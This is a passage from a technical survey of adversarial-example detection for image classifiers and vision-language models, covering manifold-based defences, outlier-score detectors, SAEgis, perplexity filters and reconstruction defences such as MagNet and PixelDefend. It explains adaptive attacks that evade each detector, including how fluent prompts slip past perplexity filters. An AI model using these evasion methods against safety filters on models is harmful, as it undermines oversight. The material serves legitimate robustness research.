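| On the pixels, with an L2 budget of 0.15 | 12.86% |
| On the pixels, same budget, after training with random noise | 92.84% |

The sizes of the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable, but allowing larger changes would not have helped the on-manifold attack, because larger changes more often altered the correct label or made the curve easier to classify.

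The errors that remained on the manifold were also easier to understand. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each curve was from one with the opposite correct label. About 53% of ordinary test errors were within 0.01875 of such a curve, compared with 6% of all test images. On-manifold adversarial examples also tended to be borderline cases that looked ambiguous to people, whereas the pixel attack worked on almost any image, even when the correct label was obvious.

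This is the clearest evidence that on-manifold errors can be rare, but it comes from a network trained on 55 times as many images as ImageNet provides. With about 33,000 images, the network's accuracy was only 89.35% even without an attack. Even with a perfect manifold test, the larger network would still misclassify about one image in twenty under the on-manifold attack.

Adding random noise to the training images worked nearly as well, without rejecting any inputs. Kindermans and Staats describe this as inflating the manifold like a balloon so that slightly altered images fall inside it. They don't expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the space to cover grows quickly with image resolution, and they note that it had been much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

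### Attacks that use image generators

For photographs, no program can draw the true manifold, but an attacker can search the images that a generative model produces. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a generator $g(z, y)$ that turns a code $z$ and a class $y$ into an image. To make a 3 that a classifier labels as an 8, they set the source class $s$ to 3 and the target class $t$ to 8, drew a random code $z^0$ with $m$ numbers, and adjusted $z$ from there to minimise

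$$-\log p_t\big(g(z,s)\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \rho,\, 0\big) - \lambda_2 \log q_s\big(g(z,s)\big)$$

The first term decreases as the attacked classifier's probability for the wrong class, $p_t$, rises. The second penalises moving any part of the code by more than ρ, which keeps the search from always ending at the same image. The third uses a separate classifier, whose probability for the source class is $q_s$, to keep the image looking like a 3. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms.

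Since these images have no original, only people can confirm what they show. Song and colleagues gave each image to five workers and took a majority vote. For two MNIST classifiers with certified robustness, 86.6% and 88.8% of the images that fooled the classifier looked like the intended digit to people. For adversarially trained classifiers, the figure ranged from 84.2% to 91.1% across three datasets. People recognised only about half of the images meant to be 1s.

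*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a higher figure for StyleGAN, a stronger generator. The majority vote of three workers matched the intended class for 99.2% of 4,800 images of scenes and objects.

However, people can recognise a digit without finding it natural. When workers saw one of Song's images next to a real digit, they picked out the synthetic one 77% to 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Many of these images may therefore lie on the generator's manifold but not on the manifold of real digits.

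Recent attacks often use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with noise and removing it in many steps. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the attacked classifier's gradient to push the image towards the wrong label at each step. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) instead optimises an image's code in the autoencoder of a pretrained diffusion model. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses a similar search to find realistic shadows and road textures that cause a driving system to map the road wrongly.

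To find out whether such images look natural, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, collected ratings from 346 people for three diffusion attacks and three that alter colours. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the images. The results for the diffusion attacks were:

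| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean human rating, altered images | Mean human rating, real images | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the two mean ratings differed by no more than 0.2, but the difference was much larger for all six attacks. ACA searches along a manifold inside the diffusion model, yet its images often only vaguely resembled the originals. The attacked classifier was adversarially trained, which probably forced the attacks to make larger changes. The ratings also measure only whether an image looks modified, so they don't show how many people still saw the original class.

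GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of real images, so it worked as a rough detector for DiffAttack, although the attacks were not designed to fool it.

Attackers may have a reason to stay near the manifold even when no detector checks for it. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that ordinary attacks transfer poorly between models because they drift off the manifold, where different models disagree. Their method runs each altered image through a filter meant to move it back toward the manifold before computing the gradient, and it improved the transfer of ten existing attacks. However, some of the filters only resize the image or reduce its colour depth, so better transfer doesn't prove that the images were closer to the manifold.

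Whether generated images count as adversarial examples depends on the definition. Song and colleagues count any realistic image that the classifier and people label differently, which includes ordinary test errors. Fazlija and colleagues count only altered versions of images that the classifier labelled correctly, which rules out images made from scratch. People must also give the altered image the same label as the original, and it must look about as unmodified as real images do.

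Neither definition limits the size of the perturbation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their attack therefore doesn't break the certified defences, which guarantee robustness only to small changes. Robust accuracy with detection also excludes these images, but a system that accepts images from strangers still has to handle them.

### What is left of the three claims

Common attacks tend to leave the manifold. The evidence is strongest on FONTS and Squiggles, where researchers had the program that drew the images. But these attacks were not designed to stay on the manifold, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who knows that a detector is in use.

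Researchers have found some adversarial inputs that lie on the manifold, in experiments on the spheres, FONTS and Squiggles. A manifold test could still be useful if on-manifold errors within the budget were rare. On Squiggles, they can be rare with enough data, but the evidence for photographs is weak. In Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the average L2 distance to an on-manifold error was 1.87. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74, so the average error was slightly outside the budget, and the attack's long steps may have exaggerated the distance.

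The claim that a detector can measure an input's distance from the manifold has the least support. The autoencoder that Shamir and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 rebuilt clean images with an average L2 error of 7.88, about 26 times the distance that ordinary PGD needed to fool the classifier. With errors that large, an adversarial image could easily appear closer to the manifold than a clean one. Kindermans and Staats point out that lenses and compression also alter photographs, which makes it hard to say where the manifold ends. They think the idea behind manifold defences has some validity, and that the main obstacle is learning the manifold accurately enough.

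## Detectors that score how unusual an input is

A detector can look for unusual inputs without a full model of the image manifold. It computes a score for how far an input lies from the training data and rejects the input if the score is too high. Some detectors compute this score from raw pixels, but others use features, the values that the classifier's hidden layers compute from the pixels, because distances between features usually reflect what an image shows better than pixel distances do.

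The detector flags an input $x$ when its score $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold τ. To get a false positive rate of about 1%, the defender computes the score for many clean images and sets τ just above 99% of the results. Unlike training an extra class, this requires no attack images. But several research groups combined two or more scores and trained the combination on attack images, which brought back some of the dependence on known attacks.

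An attacker who knows the score can include it in the attack. With $\ell$ for the misclassification term of the Carlini-Wagner attack, a general version minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \max(s(x') - \tau,\, 0)\big)$$

The last term is 0 once the detector accepts the image. This attack can fail because no nearby misclassified image has an ordinary score, or because such images exist but gradient descent doesn't find them. In the second case, the defender has little lasting protection, since the next attacker can use a different search method.

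### Principal components

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, worked directly on pixels. They computed the principal components $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of the training images, in order of decreasing variance $\lambda_j$, and "whitened" each input by dividing its coefficient on each component by that component's standard deviation:

$$z_j(x) = \frac{u_j \cdot x}{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}, \qquad s(x) = \text{Var}\big(z_j(x) : j \geq j_0\big)$$

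The score is the variance of an image's coefficients on the last principal components, along which natural images hardly vary. These components start at number 700 of 784 for MNIST and number 2,500 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

The area under the ROC curve was 100% for FGSM images on both datasets. For an iterative attack, it was 100% on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty that kept the variance within one standard deviation of the average for clean images. With this penalty, they found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

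Carlini and Wagner traced the MNIST result to the border pixels, which are almost always 0 because each digit is centred in its image. The last 74 principal components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training data, so whitening enormously magnifies any change along them. If a component has a variance of $10^{-30}$, its standard deviation is $10^{-15}$, and a shift of 0.001 along it counts as $10^{12}$ standard deviations. This helps explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel found every FGSM digit more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. The detector relied on changes to the border pixels, which typical attacks make but an attacker can easily avoid.

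CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural CIFAR-10 images and those from their own attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel's earlier success on CIFAR-10 was probably due to their large perturbations. Their FGSM step of 10/255 moves an image by about 2.2 in L2, roughly 13 times the average distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed against an undefended network.

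An attacker can also evade the detector by changing only the first principal components, which does not change the score. To find out how much harder this restriction makes the attack, Carlini and Wagner studied a defence by Bhagoji and colleagues in which the classifier sees only the first $K$ components of each digit. They trained 26 fully connected networks with different values of $K$. The most robust used 25 components and took nearly three times as much distortion to fool as the network that used all 784. It was still less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence.

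They then trained a convolutional network on digits projected onto the leading components, and it was no more robust than one trained on the original digits. Adversarial examples are therefore about as easy to find inside the flat subspace that holds most of the data as outside it. This is evidence against the simplest version of the manifold argument, which assumes the manifold is flat.

Li and Li applied principal components to the outputs of the convolutional layers instead. Their detector passes an image through a chain of linear classifiers, one per layer, and accepts it only if all of them do. They reported that the first classifier caught 80% of attacks on ImageNet with no false positives. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the first classifier caught 62% of attacks on MNIST, with a 37% false positive rate, and 56% on CIFAR-10, with a 40% false positive rate. The attacker in this test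 didn't know the detector existed.

### A test for whole batches

The statistical test that Grosse and colleagues used before they turned to an outlier class scores a batch of images. It measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a batch $x_1, \dots, x_n$ known to be clean and a suspicious batch $y_1, \dots, y_m$:

$$\text{MMD} = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(y_j) \right)$$

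Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a family of smooth functions. If both batches come from the same distribution, every function in the family should have a similar average on both. Grosse and colleagues built the family from a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two images and falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The squared MMD is then the average similarity within the first batch, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.

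They resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how much the MMD varies by chance, and rejected a batch if the probability of an MMD at least that large was below 5%. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected. One attack on a decision tree changed an average of one pixel per digit and escaped detection even in batches of 500.

The test also responds to harmless changes. The MMD was 0.105 between clean MNIST batches, 0.281 for FGSM images with an ε of 0.07, and 0.306 for mirrored digits. An alarm therefore shows that the inputs have changed, but not necessarily because of an attack.

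Carlini and Wagner found that the test failed to detect their own attack in batches of 100 MNIST images, and even in a batch of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They argue that statistical tests will not detect adversarial examples without significant modification, since MMD is among the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data. But their result covers only one kernel applied to pixels. Two unrelated photographs differ by far more than a typical Carlini-Wagner perturbation, so the perturbation barely affects the similarities that the kernel measures. A kernel applied to features might do better.

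Batches have a practical drawback too. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, only about 1% of 100-image batches contain an attack, and 99 of the images in such a batch are clean.

### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues wanted to score single images. Their density detector, which follows from their assumption that adversarial images lie off the manifold, compares an image with the training images that have the label the classifier has just given it. With $\phi(x)$ for the values in the last hidden layer, $t$ for the predicted label and $X_t$ for the training images with that label, the density is

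$$\hat{K}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

and the detector rejects the image if the density is too low. The bandwidth σ sets how near a training image has to be to count. One at a distance of σ contributes 0.37 to the sum, one at 2σ contributes 0.02, and one at 3σ contributes almost nothing. Carlini and Wagner describe the method as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a neural network to extract features.

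Feinman and colleagues combined the density with a measure of the network's uncertainty in a logistic regression trained on four kinds of attack. They counted images with random noise as ordinary inputs, so the detector couldn't succeed just by noticing that someone had altered the pixels. The area under the ROC curve was 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The weakest result was 72.2%, for FGSM on CIFAR-10.

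The two groups obtained opposite results for density on CIFAR-10. Feinman and colleagues found that the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered an image's density 92.4% of the time. Carlini and Wagner found that the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so the score usually rated it as more normal. An attacker could therefore defeat the detector on CIFAR-10 without knowing that it existed. The results probably differ because the groups used different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues used the version that alters few pixels but changes them a lot, at an average L2 distance of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version, which makes much smaller changes overall.

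On MNIST the detector did catch the L2 attack, so Carlini and Wagner designed an adaptive one. They added a second loss term,

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \hat{K}(x') - m,\; 0\big)$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\log \hat{K}$ over the training images. The term reaches 0 when the altered digit is at least as typical as the median training digit. They first ran the ordinary attack, then started from its result and adjusted the image until the detector accepted it. This worked, but raised the average distance from 2.05 to 3.81, at which people begin to notice the tampering. No other detector in the 2017 study required such large changes on MNIST.

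Hiding most of the training images from the attacker didn't make the detector harder to fool. When the defender estimated the density from 95% of the images and the attacker had only the other 5%, the attack succeeded at the same distance.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2019), Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio extended the method to several hidden layers. They compressed each layer's features to two or three dimensions with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep similar points close together, and estimated densities in the compressed space. Under three attacks, the combined system kept accuracy above 80% on MNIST and above 70% on CIFAR-10. However, the t-SNE map separated clean digits from adversarial ones only when adversarial images were included in learning it, so the detector still needed examples of attacks. They tested only attackers who were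 unaware of the detector and left adaptive attacks for later work.

### Dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty score relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen hidden units. They left dropout on after training, ran each input through the network many times, and measured how much the predictions disagreed. If $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities in run $r$ of $T$, the uncertainty is

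$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{T} \|F_r(x)\|_2^2 \;-\; \left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{T} F_r(x)\right\|_2^2$$

The uncertainty is 0 if every run gives the same probabilities. Suppose half the runs in a two-class problem give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half give 0.7 and 0.3. The first term is 0.70 and the second is 0.68, so the uncertainty is 0.02. Carlini and Wagner used 0.02 as their threshold on MNIST, where the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of clean ones.

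Feinman and colleagues' own results showed that the uncertainty score is weak against attacks that push an image well past the decision boundary. Most attacks stop soon after the label changes, which leaves the image near the boundary, where the random runs disagree. One iterative attack kept going until the image reached a region where the runs agreed. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the images it produced had higher uncertainty than their originals.

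The score nevertheless caught 75% of the Carlini-Wagner attack's images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of the detector. In their first adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner treated the detector as an extra class, as they had with Gong's and Metzen's, but it still caught 60% of the images. The combined function was hard to minimise because the uncertainty is computed from probabilities rather than logits.

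Their second attack did not use the uncertainty at all. They drew $K$ random settings of dropout, treated each as a separate fixed network with logits $Z_k$, and minimised the sum of the misclassification terms:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_k}(x')$$

If all of these networks confidently give the target label, new random runs will probably agree, so the uncertainty will be low. This attack fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time. It raised the average distance from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, where people still couldn't see the changes.

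Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. An image that fools many random versions of a network is similar to one that transfers between separately trained networks, and on CIFAR-10 such images require about four times the usual distance. Dropout therefore makes an attack with full knowledge about as hard as a transfer attack. It adds little difficulty beyond that, because the images that beat it also transfer well. On MNIST, 90% of them fooled a second network trained on different data, and 98% did so when the average distance rose to 4.23. The later Odds are Odd test also measures a network's response to randomness, but adds the noise to the input.

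### Local intrinsic dimensionality

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that density measures can miss adversarial examples. They gave an example in which an adversarial point and a normal one had the same density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the number of neighbours grew with distance at a different rate for each.

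Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point lies within a distance $r$ of $x$. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

$$\text{LID}(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

If the data fill an $m$-dimensional surface evenly around $x$, then $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$ and the formula gives $m$. Ma and colleagues estimated it from the distances $r_1 \leq \dots \leq r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

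$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log(r_k / r_i)}$$

If a point has four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimated dimension is 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. The second estimate is higher because, in a space with many dimensions, most of the volume near a point is close to the edge of the neighbourhood, so the neighbours are all about equally far away.

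An attack can change every pixel, so Ma and colleagues expected it to move an image off its low-dimensional surface. The image's neighbours would then come from several surfaces, which would raise the estimate of local dimension. They computed this estimate at every layer of the network, using 20 neighbours from a random batch of 100 clean images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images combined the estimates from all the layers. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the area under the ROC curve was 99.2% on MNIST and 98.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.4% and 93.8% for Feinman's combined detector. A detector trained only on FGSM images still reached 93.3% against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

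By contrast, a dropout detector trained on FGSM had an area under the ROC curve of just 2.65% against the iterative attack that continues past the boundary, so it nearly always rated the adversarial images as less suspicious than the others.

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner loss. Even when the detector used only one layer, the attack failed for every MNIST image and 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that including LID in the attack doesn't make detection harder.

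Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took the high failure rate as a sign that the attack was faulty. The attack had no distance limit, so a successful solution always existed. The attacker could even replace the image with a clean photograph of another class. The attack got stuck because the gradient of LID depends on the current nearest neighbours. As the image changes, other training images become its nearest neighbours, so the direction that seemed to lower the score is wrong.

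They then beat the detector without using LID in the attack, by generating adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. With an L∞ budget of 0.015, about half the common 8/255, the attack reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images and 98% of the clean ones. High LID was therefore a property of the low-confidence attacks that Ma and colleagues had tested, rather than of adversarial examples in general.

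Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also reported problems when they varied the attack's confidence, and found LID ineffective on adversarial examples made against a different network. Ma and colleagues had presented the detector to demonstrate what LID reveals about adversarial regions rather than as a finished defence, and had left attack confidence for future work.

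### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's features are from the nearest class average. They allowed for the fact that features vary more in some directions than in others. With $\mu_c$ for the average features of class $c$ and Σ for the covariance matrix shared by all classes, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

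$$s(x) = \min_c\; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image that is 1 away from the class average along the first feature scores 1, while an image that is 1 away along the second scores 100. Both images are the same Euclidean distance from the average.

Lee and colleagues justified the score with a known result. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The features of a softmax classifier do not have to follow such distributions, so the researchers checked indirectly whether they did by assigning each test image to the class whose average features were nearest. This was about as accurate as the softmax.

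Two refinements improved the score. The detector changes each input slightly to make it look more typical before scoring it, which separates ordinary and unusual images more clearly. It also combines the scores from several layers in a weighted sum, with weights set by logistic regression. At a threshold that accepted 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it detected 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner images, compared with 82.9% for LID. Weights tuned on FGSM also worked on more complex attacks.

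*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* casts doubt on this explanation for the score's success. The 2020 paper replaces the separate class averages with a single average for all the training data and detects adversarial examples from four attacks about as well. The score therefore seems to work because the attacks produce unusual features, whatever class the network assigns.

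Those experiments used standard attacks designed to fool the classifier, so the high detection rates are weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who also tries to lower the Mahalanobis distance. The detector nudges each input using the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and an attacker with full access can follow the same gradient to make an adversarial image look typical. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack on LID failed because LID depends on a changing set of neighbours, which the Mahalanobis score doesn't use. The 5% false positive rate is also well above the 1% that Carlini and Wagner recommend.

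### Sparse features in vision-language models

The idea has returned in a new form for vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. An attacker can alter a picture so that the model describes something else. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (May 2026) cites near-100% success rates for such attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It introduces a detector called SAEgis.

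SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large set and then reconstructs them. The researchers trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at a time, on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. They then compared clean and adversarial images to find out which features respond to attacks. For each feature $i$, with activation $a_{i,t}$ at image token $t$ (roughly, one patch of the image), they computed

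$$\text{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x) \cdot \log\big(1 + \#\{t : a_{i,t}(x) > 0\}\big)$$

which is high if the feature is strongly active somewhere or active in many places. They kept the 256 features whose average score rose most under attack. The detector counts how many of these are active at each token, averages the counts over the image, and rejects the image if the average is too high.

The researchers set the threshold using 100 clean images and no adversarial ones, with a target false positive rate of 2%, so it depends on the two or three images with the highest counts. They tested the detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Some tests used the dataset they had used to choose the features, and others used a different one, such as medical scans instead of everyday photographs. The table gives averages over three attacks. Precision is the share of alarms that were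 correct.

| Detector | Precision, same dataset | Attacks caught, same dataset | Precision, new dataset | Attacks caught, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states, three layers | 97.6% | 98.6% | 71.4% | 99.9% |
| PIP (attention patterns) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 96.8% | 70.4% |
| SAEgis, one layer | 98.1% | 89.9% | 93.3% | 85.3% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.7% | 97.0% | 93.1% | 96.2% |

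PIP, an earlier detector, asks the model an irrelevant question about the image and classifies the resulting attention pattern. SAEgis performed best when the dataset changed, but it did not always meet its target of a 2% false positive rate. When the researchers chose features and set the threshold on medical images and then tested on everyday ones, the three-layer version caught every image from one attack with a precision of 81.9%. With 100 adversarial and 100 clean images in the test set, it wrongly rejected about 22 clean images instead of two. If attacks were rare, most alarms would be false even at a 2% rate.

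SAEgis also depends on attack images more than the basic recipe does. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations of clean and adversarial images almost equally well, so reconstruction error, the obvious measure of unusualness, was little help. Detection worked only after the researchers used attacks to select features. As few as ten adversarial images gave reasonable results, but features chosen with one attack did not always respond to another. In one such test, the single-layer version caught only 35% of attacks, although combining three layers raised this to 99%.

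The paper reports no test against attackers who know about SAEgis. All three attacks were designed to fool vision-language models in general, not to keep the 256 features inactive. An attacker with the model and the autoencoder could add the features' activations to the loss, much as Carlini and Wagner did with kernel density. The results therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the detector, and several of the 2017 detectors also appeared to work well against such attackers.

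### Perplexity filters for text

Perplexity filters apply the same method to text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the ones before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. If each token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is too high. This works well against the near-random strings that some automated attacks on language models produce, but much less well against fluent attacks, which a person can write or a search can find by penalising high perplexity. Filters can also reject legitimate but unusual text, such as computer code or text in a language that is rare in the model's training data.

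## Detectors that rebuild the input with a generative model

A perplexity filter uses a generative model only to score its input, but an image model can also rebuild the input. The defender trains the model on natural images and uses it to turn each input $x$ into a similar image, $R(x)$, that the model can produce. The distance between $x$ and $R(x)$ roughly measures how far $x$ lies from the manifold. Ideally, this distance is very small for a clean photograph and larger for an input off the manifold.

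A detector compares the two images. It rejects the input if the gap is too large or if the classifier's answer changes:

$$\|x - R(x)\| > \tau \quad \text{or} \quad f(x) \neq f(R(x))$$

Purification uses the same reconstruction step to clean the input. The system discards $x$ and returns the label $f(R(x))$, so it never rejects an input. Most published robust accuracies for these models measure purification, so they are only indirect evidence about detection.

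Both uses need a model that reconstructs natural images accurately but other inputs poorly. A model that reproduces every pixel also reproduces the attacker's changes, while one that blurs its input produces a large reconstruction error even on clean photographs.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines detection and purification, using an autoencoder trained to copy clean images. One type of detector rejects an image $x$ if the error in its reconstruction $R(x)$ is too large. Another compares the classifier's probabilities for $x$ and $R(x)$ using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Images that pass every detector go through an autoencoder once more, and the classifier labels the result. Meng and Chen expected the detectors to catch large perturbations and the purification step to remove small ones.

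Probabilities are hard to compare when the classifier is very confident. Suppose the logits are 50, 20 and 0 for an image and 40, 30 and 0 for its reconstruction. The first class gets a probability above 0.9999 both times, and the divergence is about 0.00002. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 10, the first class's probability is 0.947 for the image and 0.721 for the reconstruction, and the divergence is about 0.05.

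MagNet sets its detectors' thresholds using clean images only, allowing each detector a false positive rate of 0.1% on MNIST and 0.5% or 1% on CIFAR-10. Against a Carlini-Wagner L2 attacker who didn't know about the defence, it rejected or correctly labelled 99.5% of adversarial images on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. MagNet reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

The CIFAR-10 autoencoder probably did not learn a manifold and is closer to a learned noise filter. Its hidden layers have three channels and no pooling, so they hold about as many numbers as the image, and the network does not have to compress its input. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is also less effective against attacks that minimise the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, even if the attacker does not know that MagNet is in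 use.

Meng and Chen acknowledged that an attacker who knows the autoencoder can defeat the purification step completely, so they trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each input. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to about 80% on CIFAR-10. But their attacker targeted only one of the eight. The attack succeeded against that autoencoder nearly every time and against the others about 7% of the time, so choosing at random gives an accuracy of 7/8 × 93%, or about 81%. They didn't test an attacker who targets all eight.

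Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, supplied that attacker. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for images that would fool all of them. With $R_j$ for the purifiers, $D_j$ for the detectors' scores and $\tau_j$ for their thresholds, they minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

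where $\ell$ is the misclassification term and $c$ and $d$ are weights. They then sent the images to a separately trained MagNet whose parameters the attack had not used. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with an undefended classifier.

In the same paper, they broke APE-GAN, which purifies images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Purification moved the adversarial images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. The attack made the purifier strengthen the faint lines it was supposed to remove.

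### PixelDefend and the missing gradient

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, row by row. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Their detector ranks an input's probability among those of the $N$ training images and computes

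$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : p(x_i^{\text{train}}) \leq p(x)\}}{N+1}$$

If only 499 of 50,000 training images are no more probable than the input, the p-value is about 0.01. Rejecting every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less would wrongly reject about 1% of clean images, provided their probabilities are distributed like those of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the test worked best against attacks with larger perturbations. It also flagged images with random noise, most of which the classifier still labelled correctly, so a low p-value indicates that an image has been altered but not that it will fool the classifier.

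PixelDefend, the purifier, goes through the image in order and replaces each pixel value with the most probable value within 16 of the original on the 0-to-255 scale. With an ordinary classifier and an L∞ attack budget of 8/255, Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, up from 0% without purification. Combining the purifier with an adversarially trained classifier raised the accuracy to 70%.

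They also tried to attack the purifier and classifier together. Computing the gradient through thousands of successive pixel choices took ten hours for 100 images, and the gradient became too small to use. They saw the failure as evidence that such attacks are difficult.

Athalye and colleagues avoided the gradient of the purifier altogether. Their technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence to see what it outputs, but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. Since a purifier returns an image close to its input, the simplest substitute is a function that returns the input unchanged:

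$$\nabla_x L(R(x), y) \approx \nabla_u L(u, y)\big|_{u = R(x)}$$

Rounding shows why BPDA can work. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, so that 0.37 becomes 0.4. A tiny change to 0.37 doesn't change the output, so the true gradient is 0. BPDA instead calculates how the classifier's loss would change if the rounded value, 0.4, went up or down. If the loss rises with the value, the attack keeps increasing the pixel until it passes 0.45 and the defence rounds it to 0.5.

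The attack still has to run the real purifier at each step. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for both the output and the gradient, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9% at the same budget. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues did not test the p-value detector.

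### Defense-GAN and the imperfect search

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) rebuilt each image with a GAN's generator $G$. For each input, the defence searches for the code $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

Defense-GAN runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting codes and keeps the code $z^*$ whose generated image $G(z^*)$ is closest to the input. The purifier gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier in place of the input, while the detector rejects the input if its distance from $G(z^*)$ exceeds a threshold. Samangouei and colleagues tested the detector only on FGSM images made against a substitute model. Detection improved with more steps and restarts, but the detector detected small perturbations poorly at low false positive rates.

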